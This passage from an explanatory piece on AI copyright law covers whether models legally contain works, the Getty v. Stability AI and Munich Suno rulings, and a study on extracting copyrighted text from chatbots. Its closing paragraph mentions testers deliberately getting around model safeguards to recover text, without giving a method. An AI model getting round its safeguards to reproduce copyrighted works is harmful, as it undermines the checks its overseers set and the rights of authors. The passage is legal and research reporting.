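Experts disagree about whether a model legally contains a work. Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation* reports that some say it does not, because it holds only scattered information that it assembles in response to a prompt. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court found no memorisation in the image model at issue. An appeal hearing is scheduled for November 10, 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich court compared the Suno model to an MP3 file, which also stores music in an altered and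 incomplete form.

How testers obtain the text may matter as much as the amount they recover. Ahmed and colleagues note that deliberately getting around a model's safeguards could affect a copyright claim. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, so their results are closer than Claude's more complete copy to the kind of evidence that persuaded the Munich court.
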